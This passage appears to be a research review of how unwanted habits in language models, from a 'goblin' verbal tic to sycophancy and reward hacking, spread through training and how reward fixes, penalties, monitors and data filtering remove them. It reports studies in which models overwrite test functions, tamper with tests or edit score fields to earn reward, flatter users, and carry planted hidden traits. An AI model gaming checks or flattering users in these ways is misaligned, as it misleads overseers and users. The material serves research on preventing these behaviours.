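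The experiments broadly followed it. At the start, about 13 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong. Under GRPO, that share fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and rose by about 66 points when a single wrong answer worked on all of them. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, so the problems shared no parameters. The number of problems accepting the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. For some wrong answers, however, the direction of the effect depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Li and colleagues also planted the wrong answers in the model beforehand, and the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to a large language model.

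The arithmetic suggests why a verbal tic might spread more easily than a wrong answer. A wrong answer loses the reward on every problem where the checker rejects it, so training makes it less likely across all those problems. An otherwise good answer that mentions a goblin may keep its full reward. If the rewards on ordinary prompts did not depend on whether an answer mentioned goblins, they would not have offset the increase caused by the Nerdy prompts. OpenAI has not published enough about its other rewards to check this.

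Li and colleagues also compared two corrections to the checker, starting from a model that had learned both a single wrong answer accepted on all 64 problems and 64 different wrong answers accepted on one problem each. Each correction removed 64 of the checker's errors. After training, the model's accuracy was 98.7 per cent if the checker stopped accepting the shared answer and 90.9 per cent if it stopped accepting the 64 separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The number of faulty scores a reward fix removes is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help.

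### When one behaviour brings out another

Training can also produce a behaviour that nobody rewarded or demonstrated. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for this broad generalisation as still contested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This fits the idea that how a behaviour spreads is partly determined before fine-tuning begins.

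Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created a link between two behaviours. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and also urges people to give up their human friends. They trained a model on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, and it showed no sign of discouraging friendships. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that contained only the rubber-duck science, and it began telling users to give up their friendships. A model that received the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents did not do this.

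Across three invented characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers to questions designed to test for it. The effect depended on which behaviour was trained. In one of the models, fine-tuning on similar behaviours instead, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher, brought it out in at most 10 per cent of answers. The links also formed chains. When one set of documents paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of relevant answers, even though no document mentioned both the duck style and whisky.

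Hahm and colleagues prevented this with unlearning when they knew which behaviour to look for. Before the final fine-tuning, they used 1,000 examples of the hidden behaviour to make such answers less likely. The final fine-tuning still taught the intended behaviour, and the hidden one appeared in none of the 100 test answers for each character. The researchers present this as a proof of principle, because a developer who has not discovered the link cannot write the examples. They do not report whether further training could bring the behaviour back.

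*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about this area of research, because it found that an apparent cure for emergent misalignment came largely from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. A small number of good examples had seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The experiments on personas and on Ducky are less exposed to this problem, because each compared models that had received the same behavioural examples. But a developer who tests a repair on data that looks different from the original training data could easily be misled.

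### Where a repair would have to act

If the default persona has the habit, the developer has to correct it under the default prompt. Corrective training under the Nerdy prompt alone would mostly improve Nerdy answers, and the weaker habit could remain in other users' answers. Training only under the default prompt might miss whatever is tied to the Nerdy prompt. The safest course would be to train under both, and under some personas in between. This assumes that removing a behaviour works the same way as learning one, but the persona experiments tested only learning.

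To remove the behaviour, the developer would need to train on prompts where the model still produces it. Even thousands of prompts that never produce a goblin would contribute almost nothing, however well their scores were corrected. The developer would not have to cover every context, though, because penalising the behaviour on some prompts would also reduce it on others that share the relevant parameters.

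If behaviours are coupled, the developer would have to check more than the habit itself. A model that has absorbed text in which nerdy playfulness and goblins go together could start mentioning goblins again when it is later rewarded for playfulness, even if the reward gives no credit for goblins. Searching the new training data for "goblin" would not reveal the problem, but prompting the model might. Hahm and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for one behaviour also brought out the hidden behaviour coupled with it in 45 to 56 per cent of answers, depending on the character. A developer could therefore ask the repaired model to be playful and nerdy, and count how often it mentions goblins, before deciding to reward that style again.

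## What does correcting the reward do to a model that already has the behaviour?

When a developer corrects a faulty reward and resumes training, how much the learned behaviour declines depends mainly on whether the new reward penalises it or is neutral towards it, and on which earlier model the training keeps the policy close to. A short calculation shows how much each factor matters. It assumes that the developer can correct the reward, which is much harder for flattery than for a word like "goblin".

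### The policy that training aims for

Reinforcement learning for language models often balances two aims: earning reward and staying close to an earlier model, called the reference model. For a prompt x, it tries to maximise

(average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model at the start of the run. D is the KL divergence, the measure of difference that persona-preserving regularisation also uses. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

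The policy that maximises this quantity has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The left-hand side is the probability that the best policy gives to answer y after prompt x. The right-hand side multiplies the answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r(x, y) / β) to get a weight, so each additional β of reward multiplies that weight by about 2.72. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the weights over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

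Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. To see why no other policy does better, we can rewrite the quantity that training maximises as

−β · D(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π*. The second term does not depend on the policy.

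Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the relative frequency they had in the reference model. No finite penalty can eliminate an answer that the reference model sometimes gives, because the exponential of any number is positive.

### Deleting the bonus restores the reference rate

Suppose the reward treats answers with and without goblins alike, except for a bonus b when a goblin appears. The formula then gives

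odds of a goblin under π* = odds under π_ref × exp(b / β)

where the odds are the probability of a goblin divided by the probability of none. If the reference model mentions goblins in 0.1 per cent of answers and the bonus is 2β, the odds rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and the habit reaches about 0.73 per cent. If the developer deletes the bonus and trains again with the same reference model, the factor becomes exp(0), which is 1. The habit returns to 0.1 per cent, not to zero.

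Suppose the developer trains the next model on the affected model's outputs, much as OpenAI reused rollouts, so that the new reference model mentions goblins in 0.73 per cent of answers. Deleting the bonus then stops the rate from rising but does not lower it, because a neutral reward does not push the policy away from the reference. Keeping the bonus would raise the rate to about 5.2 per cent, and one more round of the same kind would raise it to 29 per cent.

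| Reward in the next run | Result if the reference model is at 0.1% | Result if the reference model is at 0.73% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 2β kept | 0.73% | 5.2% |
| Bonus deleted | 0.1% | 0.73% |
| Penalty of 2β instead | 0.014% | 0.1% |

The choice of reference model matters as much as the correction. If the reference model has the habit, the KL penalty preserves it, as persona-preserving regularisation does. If the reference is an older model without the habit, the penalty reduces the habit even when the reward neither favours nor penalises it. But the penalty also weakens everything else the policy has learned since that older model, except where the reward supports it.

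These numbers are illustrative and assume that nothing else in the reward favours goblins. If playful answers contain more goblins, a developer who deletes the goblin bonus but keeps rewarding playfulness leaves part of the bonus in place. With 0.5β of it left, a habit at 0.73 per cent would rise to 1.2 per cent.

The formula also assumes that training runs until the policy reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target from approximating it, and a training run can fail at either step. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that GRPO and similar methods optimise objectives that only approximate the exact one. Real runs also stop after a set number of steps. An affected model trained with a neutral reward and a clean reference might therefore end up between 0.73 and 0.1 per cent. The formula does not apply if the developer uses no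 KL penalty. The optimum then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, and the earlier model matters only as a starting point.

### Why a penalty weakens as it succeeds

A penalty acts directly against the habit, but only through answers that contain it. If a share q of the answers has the habit and each one loses p points, the average loss is p × q. The resulting push on the habit's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) is

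−p · q(1 − q)

When the model shows the behaviour 20 per cent of the time, the push is 0.16p. It falls to about 0.02p at 2 per cent and about 0.001p at 0.1 per cent, which is 160 times weaker than at 20 per cent. If the reference model has the habit, the KL penalty also opposes the change more strongly as the policy moves away from that model.

Sampling makes the effect patchy as well. In a group of n rollouts, the chance that at least one shows the habit is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For groups of eight, this gives:

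| Share of answers with the habit | Groups of eight with at least one example |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 0.73% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing about a habit from a group in which no answer shows it. In a run with 32 prompts per step, a habit present in 2 per cent of answers would appear in about five groups per step, while one present in 0.1 per cent would appear in one group roughly every four steps.

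The developer cannot always make up for this with a larger penalty. Standard GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one of eight otherwise equal answers mentions a goblin, it scores about two and a half standard deviations below average, whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. The penalty's size matters more when the answers differ in other ways, because a small penalty may leave an excellent answer above average even though it mentions a goblin.

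It is more useful to find more examples of the habit, by sampling more answers per prompt or choosing prompts that bring it out. If a Nerdy-style prompt produces goblins in 20 per cent of answers, five groups in six would contain at least one such answer. Experiments are needed to show whether the resulting drop would last through later training.

### Repairing a reward model

OpenAI could remove the entire reward signal that favoured goblins, because it existed to encourage a personality that the company had retired. Correcting a reward model that favours flattery is harder, because the same model also scores accuracy and helpfulness, and the developer has to remove one preference while leaving the others intact.

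Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for unwanted preferences in five reward models and tried to remove them. Four were at or near the top of a leading benchmark for reward models, RewardBench2, and the fifth was an older and weaker model. They found problems in all five:

- The older model favoured long answers. Developers had trained the newer ones to avoid this, and those models tended to penalise long answers instead. One from the Allen Institute for AI preferred a concise correct answer to a wrong one 81 per cent of the time on school mathematics, but managed this only 56 per cent of the time when the correct answer was wordy.
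- All of them disliked expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.
- Their accuracy depended on where the correct answer stood in a list of options.
- They favoured agreement with the user. On questions where a reward model preferred the correct answer when left alone, a user's wrong suggestion made it prefer the wrong one 24 to 63 per cent of the time.
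- Their scores correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues' correction works on the activations inside the reward model. To remove the dislike of doubt, for example, they gave the model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they expressed uncertainty. They averaged the final-layer activations for the uncertain answers and for the direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that represents uncertainty. When the reward model scores a new answer with activations h, the correction replaces them with

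h′ = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point in the direction p, and the subtraction removes only that part, so the final step, which turns activations into a score, cannot use it. The method does not change the reward model's parameters, and it needed between a few hundred and about 1,200 examples from each dataset.

Correcting the reward worked well on the simpler biases. The Allen Institute's model's accuracy rose from 56 to 76 per cent when the correct answer was wordy and stayed at about 81 per cent when it was concise. The average penalty for expressing doubt fell to within 4 points of zero for every model. The correction for position helped some models and barely changed others. With the corrections for length, doubt and position combined, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

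Sycophancy was different. On a broad set of reasoning questions, one model sided with a user who was wrong 36.5 per cent of the time, and removing the direction for agreement reduced this to 16.0 per cent. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also sided less often with a user who was right, down from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. The Allen Institute's model became more sycophantic on mathematics. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with signals the reward model needs. This is plausible, because users are often right, and a good reward model should agree with them when they are.

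They did not test verbal tics. I expect the method to work better on tics than on sycophancy, because a preference for one word is probably more like a preference for length.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* targets harder cases, where simple linear correlations miss the bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the signals behind reward-model biases mostly in the early layers, whereas Fein and colleagues intervene at the last layer.

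Fein and colleagues used their corrected reward models to choose among finished answers, and the length correction raised accuracy on mathematics from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. They did not use the reward models to train a language model, so their results do not show whether a model that had learned to flatter would stop.

### Training around a reward that stays flawed

Developers can't always correct a reward, even when they know what is wrong with it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., 2025) gives several reasons. Reward models probably favour sycophancy because the people who supplied the comparisons favoured it, and there is no obvious way to collect human judgements without that bias. Relabelling the data may also cost too much. Other flaws are inherent in the type of signal. For example, automatic tests reward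 code that passes them, even if nobody could maintain it. A developer may also suspect only that the model is "overfitting to the evaluation criteria", which is too vague to turn into new labels.

Recontextualization changes the prompts and keeps the reward function the same. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, such as an instruction to be honest with the user, and the reward function scores the answer. Before updating the parameters, the developer replaces the prompt with a more permissive one, such as an instruction to lie. A good answer then teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour. If a bad answer earns a high score, the model learns to misbehave when told to, which is less harmful than learning to misbehave when told not to.

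Azarbal and colleagues tested recontextualization on sycophancy, on two kinds of test-gaming, and on a reward model that preferred lies which a weak lie detector had missed. In each setting, it reduced the misbehaviour compared with ordinary training on the same flawed reward. It was less useful when the reward was good. With a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, the model was deceptive in 4.4 per cent of answers after ordinary training and 6.0 per cent after recontextualization. In the sycophancy experiment, recontextualization also lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions by about 2 points.

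The reverse experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on a corrected reward. The researchers encouraged misbehaviour while the model was answering, then removed the encouragement for the update. The model learned to exploit its tests even though every label was correct. A model that already has a habit is similar in that it brings the habit to training without any instruction. If an answer deserves its high score but still shows traces of the habit, the update can reinforce them.

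Most of these experiments test prevention, but there is some evidence that recontextualized training can also reduce a behaviour the model already has. In one test-gaming setting, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini gamed the criteria less after this training than before it.

### Penalties and screening in a controlled test

A benchmark built on Qwen3-4B compares ways to stop a model from learning to exploit a loophole in the reward. As in the programming experiment on personas, the model trains with GRPO and can earn full marks for a wrong solution, here by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Before training, it exploited the loophole or tried to in only 0.09 per cent of answers, but that was enough for the reward to amplify. The model began exploiting the loophole heavily after 80 to 100 training steps, and by step 200 it did so in about 79 per cent of test answers.

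The researchers added monitors that flagged suspected exploits, and tried two responses to a flag. The first was a penalty, which subtracted as many points as a correct solution earns. The second was screening, which dropped the flagged answer from the update, so the model was neither rewarded nor penalised for it. Screening is similar to deleting a bonus. They ran each combination of monitor and response three times.

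With a perfect monitor, the exploit rate stayed at about 0 per cent with the penalty and reached 0.9 per cent with screening. Some answers solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function. The monitor did not count these as exploits, so they were still rewarded, and the model overwrote the function more and more often. Similarly, goblins could persist in good answers after the developer stopped rewarding them.

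The difference was larger with weaker monitors. One was a language model that judged only about half of the answers correctly but caught most of the exploits. With this monitor, the exploit took over in two of three screening runs, while the penalty still gave some protection. Across all monitors, perfect and imperfect, exploitation rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. However, screening preserved about 2.3 points more coding performance at equal monitor accuracy, because wrongly penalising good code discourages the model from writing it, while screening only discards it.

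The penalty run that failed shows how a correction can be too small. Its monitor was right 90 per cent of the time. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5, so an exploit scored 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it did not. On average, that comes to

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Most solutions were wrong, and an honest but wrong solution scored only 0.5, so training continued to favour the exploit. A penalty of 4 points would have brought the exploit's average score down to −0.1, but innocent answers that the monitor flagged would also have lost more points.

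The benchmark also included inoculation prompting, a method related to recontextualization. The developer asks the model to exploit the loophole during training and drops the request afterwards, hoping the model will exploit it only when asked. The protection was incomplete and varied greatly between runs.

All the interventions were in place from the first step, when the model hardly ever used the exploit. None of the runs started from the model that used it 79 per cent of the time. The results are good evidence that a penalty is better than a neutral reward at preventing a habit, but they do not show how well it would remove an existing one.

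### When a penalty moves the habit to a substitute

A penalty on one feature leaves the reward for similar features in place. Suppose a reference model mentions goblins in 1 per cent of answers and other creatures in another 1 per cent, and the reward gives both a bonus of 2β because both seem playful. At the optimum, each reaches about 6.6 per cent. If the developer then penalises the word "goblin" so heavily that it almost disappears, the other creatures rise to about 7.0 per cent. If those outputs train the next reference model and the bonus stays, the other creatures reach 36 per cent one round later, and a search for goblins would miss the increase.

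Removing the bonus for playfulness would avoid this, which supports OpenAI's decision to remove the whole signal. The company had already found other creature words when it searched its training data.

The substitute can also be much less like the original habit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO and one of the reward models from the earlier study. To make its answers shorter, they subtracted points from the reward in proportion to length. They compared no penalty with two sizes of penalty, and ran each of the three versions four times.

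| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separated right answers from wrong (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty probably had this effect because expressions of doubt lengthen answers and already tend to get lower scores from reward models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Sycophancy did not change measurably either, so a penalty on one bias does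 not necessarily affect all the others.

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, testing whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones and whether its scores still depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the trained policy, according to the formula for the optimum, depends on the reference model as well as the reward, and a fixed collection of answers may contain no information about the reference model. In their proof, the same corrected reward gets identical results on the check but produces four different outcomes with four different reference models.

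To tell these outcomes apart, the developer has to optimise against the corrected reward, with at least a short training run or best-of-N sampling, and then measure the quality of the new answers and other likely biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported all of this. Twelve showed that the resulting policy improved but did not show that other biases were unchanged. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these was Fein and colleagues' correction, which improved results with four of the five reward models in the new test but not with the fifth.

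## Does filtering the training data stop the behaviour from coming back?

OpenAI also filtered the training data for creature words, because correcting the reward does not remove examples of the habit already in that data. How much a filter helps depends on whether it can detect the habit, and on whether a model can also learn the habit from examples that look clean.

Filtering the training data mainly helps the next model, provided that model starts from a checkpoint without the behaviour. This is because filtering, like deleting a bonus from the reward, does not discourage a behaviour the model has already learned.

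### What a filter can act on

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes filters that act on single tokens, longer spans or whole examples. Suppose an answer about sorting algorithms calls a bug a "little goblin". A filter on whole examples discards the entire answer, including a good explanation of sorting, while a token filter removes only the offending words and leaves the rest for training.

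The developer also needs a way to find the training examples that show the habit. Searching for a list of words takes little compute and is easy to check. The developer can instead run each example through a model and measure how strongly the model's activations point in a direction that represents a concept, such as playfulness. This can catch a playful answer that contains none of the listed words, but it also flags playful answers that the developer wanted to keep.

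Any filter can miss variants of the habit and discard legitimate text. A filter for the word "goblin" misses "mischievous little cave-dweller" and removes answers about folklore and fantasy games. OpenAI had the problem of discarding legitimate text with "frog", a word its models mostly used legitimately.

### A filter that catches 95 per cent

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 answers from a model, and 10 per cent of them contain a tic. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the tics removes 9,500 answers and leaves 500 tics among 90,500 examples, or 0.55 per cent. Now suppose a fresh copy of the base model learns the tic at that rate, and the developer filters its outputs in the same way to train the next copy. If the filter misses a random 5 per cent of the tics each time, the odds of the tic are multiplied by 0.05 with each generation, and it soon disappears.

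However, a word search misses the same variants every time rather than a random share of the tics, so it removes nothing more once the listed words are gone. If some part of the reward still favours playfulness, the variants can become more common. The last column of the table shows the result if this leftover reward doubles their odds in each generation.

| Generation | Random misses | Same variants missed every time | Same variants missed, and still rewarded |
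|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.028% | 0.55% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0014% | 0.55% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.00007% | 0.55% | 8.2% |

From the first generation on, the word search would find nothing in the last two columns. A developer who used the same search to clean the data and to measure the result would conclude that the tic was gone, even though it was returning towards its original level.

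The share of removed answers that are legitimate also grows over time. Suppose another 1,000 answers in each generation mention goblins because the user asked about them. In the first round, these make up about a tenth of what the filter removes. If the filter misses tics at random, the second round would remove roughly 500 tics and 1,000 legitimate answers, so about two-thirds of the removed answers would be legitimate.

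Real models may not reproduce the proportions in their data. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which Roe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a base model on text showing a trait, restarting from the base model each time. The seven traits tested usually held steady or faded, and in the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing got worse. This is consistent with the columns without a leftover reward. But the few examples that filtering misses can be enough to teach a behaviour. *Countdown-Code*, which studies models that can either solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the test, found that models could learn to tamper when as little as 1 per cent of their fine-tuning data showed tampering.

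### Goblins planted on purpose

Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B during post-training to test remedies under controlled conditions. The traits were cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality, overconfidence and "Goblin Weave", which made the model bring goblins into its answers.

In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, 5 per cent of the prompts had answers rewritten to show the trait. The model was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. For 5 per cent of the DPO prompts, the preferred answer had the trait and the rejected one did not. The poisoned model discussed goblins in half of its answers to a set of standard test questions, so a trait can be far more common in a model's outputs than in its training data.

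Bhalla and colleagues then tried four ways to stop the training from teaching the trait:

- Token filtering removed the words that expressed it.
- Reward shaping subtracted a measure of the trait, read from the model's activations, from the reward.
- Activation steering pushed the activations towards the trait during training, so that the model had less need to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting asked for the trait during training only.

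The aim was to return each trait to its level in a model trained on the original data. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, though some traits fell more than others. Token filtering was the least reliable method for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which no particular set of words expresses. Of the five traits, only Goblin Weave is defined by specific words.

The researchers did not test a filter on whole examples. They knew exactly which examples they had poisoned, so removing them would have recreated ordinary training. A developer trying to remove a habit that a model learned by accident has no list of the examples that caused it.

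The side effects appeared in experiments with real preference data, which had taught the model to overuse bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A string search can count each of these, so the measurements did not depend on a judge's opinion. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, generally returning the formatting to its level before DPO with little loss of accuracy on standard tests. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others as well, and some of the detectors were in effect recognising decorated text in general. Detectors built from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many narrow features, caused fewer side effects but removed less of the target formatting. A concept filter aimed at goblins could similarly make a model less playful overall, which the developer may not want.

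Two other results show the limits of filtering a single stage. Bhalla and colleagues used a pattern search to remove examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They found many more examples in the SFT data, and suggest that the remaining preference data strengthened a tendency the model had already learned from SFT. General sycophancy was also high before DPO began. Stronger reward shaping brought it back down only to about that level, and strengthening it further reduced accuracy. A developer who filters goblins out of the preference data but leaves them in the SFT data could expect similar problems.

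### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's trait from data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
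2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on the remaining numbers, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses the same design, with 10,000 training examples and 50 test questions. The effect can be large. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 50.4 per cent after fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

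In the original experiments, the student had to start from the same base model as the teacher or from one that behaved very similarly. A short calculation suggests why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how each parameter affects the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If a student starts from the original model and takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by

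step = η · JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η · |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student in roughly the teacher's direction, if it moves it at all, and the teacher's love of cats is part of that direction. The calculation does not guarantee that the student will acquire that particular trait. It also breaks down if the student starts from different parameters, because the same change can then have quite different effects.

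Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share their starting weights for a preference to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is essentially arbitrary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights. They worked mostly with small models of 160 million parameters, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no planted preference.

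| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same design, different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer can happen between models that don't share an origin, but transfer through numbers is much more common and much stronger when they do. The strongest results between different models in the Pythia family, which includes the 160-million-parameter models, often required long fine-tuning that damaged the student's general language ability.

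Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. They replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies. The random numbers still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in the small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another model family.

The effect is also sensitive to the training method and the prompt. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added parameters, but not when they fine-tuned the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning in one small model, so an adapter is not always necessary. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with its usual system prompt did so in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one.

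Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait could survive repeated filtering. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls, had each write number sequences, and removed everything except digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on those numbers, had it write the numbers for the next copy, and continued this way for ten generations. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls, but their activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'.

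This filter let no words through, so no filter on words could be stricter, yet the trait declined far more slowly than the tic in the 95 per cent example. However, the conditions favoured the trait, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for producing a lot of usable numbers, and every test question asked for a choice of animal.

Ordinary chat data can carry a trait in a similar way. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) removed every chat answer that a grader flagged as showing a teacher's quirk, but the students still learned about the quirk to much the same extent.

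### Good answers that teach a bad habit

In the experiments with numbers, the training data had no apparent connection to the trait. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested a setup closer to ordinary post-training, using recontextualization in reverse.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the incorrect one. The model wrote such code in 28 per cent of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model and manual checks to remove any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples.

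The model cheated less after training on these examples with the original prompt attached. Without the prompt, training on the same answers made it cheat significantly more than it had before training, even though every answer was honest.

The filter had judged only the final code, but the answers also included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noticed that a test was wrong. With the prompt removed, the model was learning to think about the tests without being asked. The researchers did not train on the code alone, so the experiment does not separate the effect of this reasoning from a subliminal effect. The data also affected other models, which suggests that the reasoning accounts for at least part of the effect.

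The result also depended on how much the model cheated to begin with. Training on the filtered answers without their original prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. This training always left more cheating than training on the same answers with the prompt. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains cheating in today's leading models.

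Models can also pass on cheating by demonstrating it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train models in four settings with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model could edit the field that held its score instead of solving the task. Fine-tuning a student model on the outputs of a model that had learned to cheat made the student cheat more, and Chen worries that such habits could build up over generations of models. IBM's account gives no rates and does not mention removing the cheating examples first, so it supports filtering as a precaution but does not show whether filtering works.

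### Which results apply to a verbal tic

For a tic, the biggest problem is probably ordinary examples of it left in the training data. A developer can find most of them by combining a word search with a broader check for the style in which the tic appears, and applying both to every stage of training. The evidence on cheating applies less well to tics. A model that inherits cheating from its teacher can get more reward by cheating wherever the same loophole exists, whereas mentioning goblins brings no extra reward once the developer has removed the bonus for it.

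The experiment with honest code is more relevant, because OpenAI's models also wrote answers under a prompt that encouraged the unwanted style. If a developer took answers written under the Nerdy prompt, deleted those with creature words, and trained the next model on the rest without the prompt, the model would learn to be nerdy and playful by default. That could make it more likely to mention goblins, even though that data mentioned none. Nobody appears to have tested this with a tic, and OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompts with the answers it reused. A developer can avoid the risk by keeping each answer with its prompt in the training data. One commenter on the coding experiment suggested going further by treating everything written under a bad prompt as contaminated.

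Subliminal learning could pass a tic from one model to the next if a developer trains both from the same base. The effect would probably be weak, because the experiments used teachers with a very strong preference and asked the students about it directly, whereas a tic such as mentioning goblins has to appear in answers about something else. But a tic may pass on more easily than a real preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not establish whether a student had acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept the teacher favoured, and the concept is enough for a tic. The student may also acquire a related trait, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, so a developer who counts only mentions of goblins could miss an increase in mentions of trolls.

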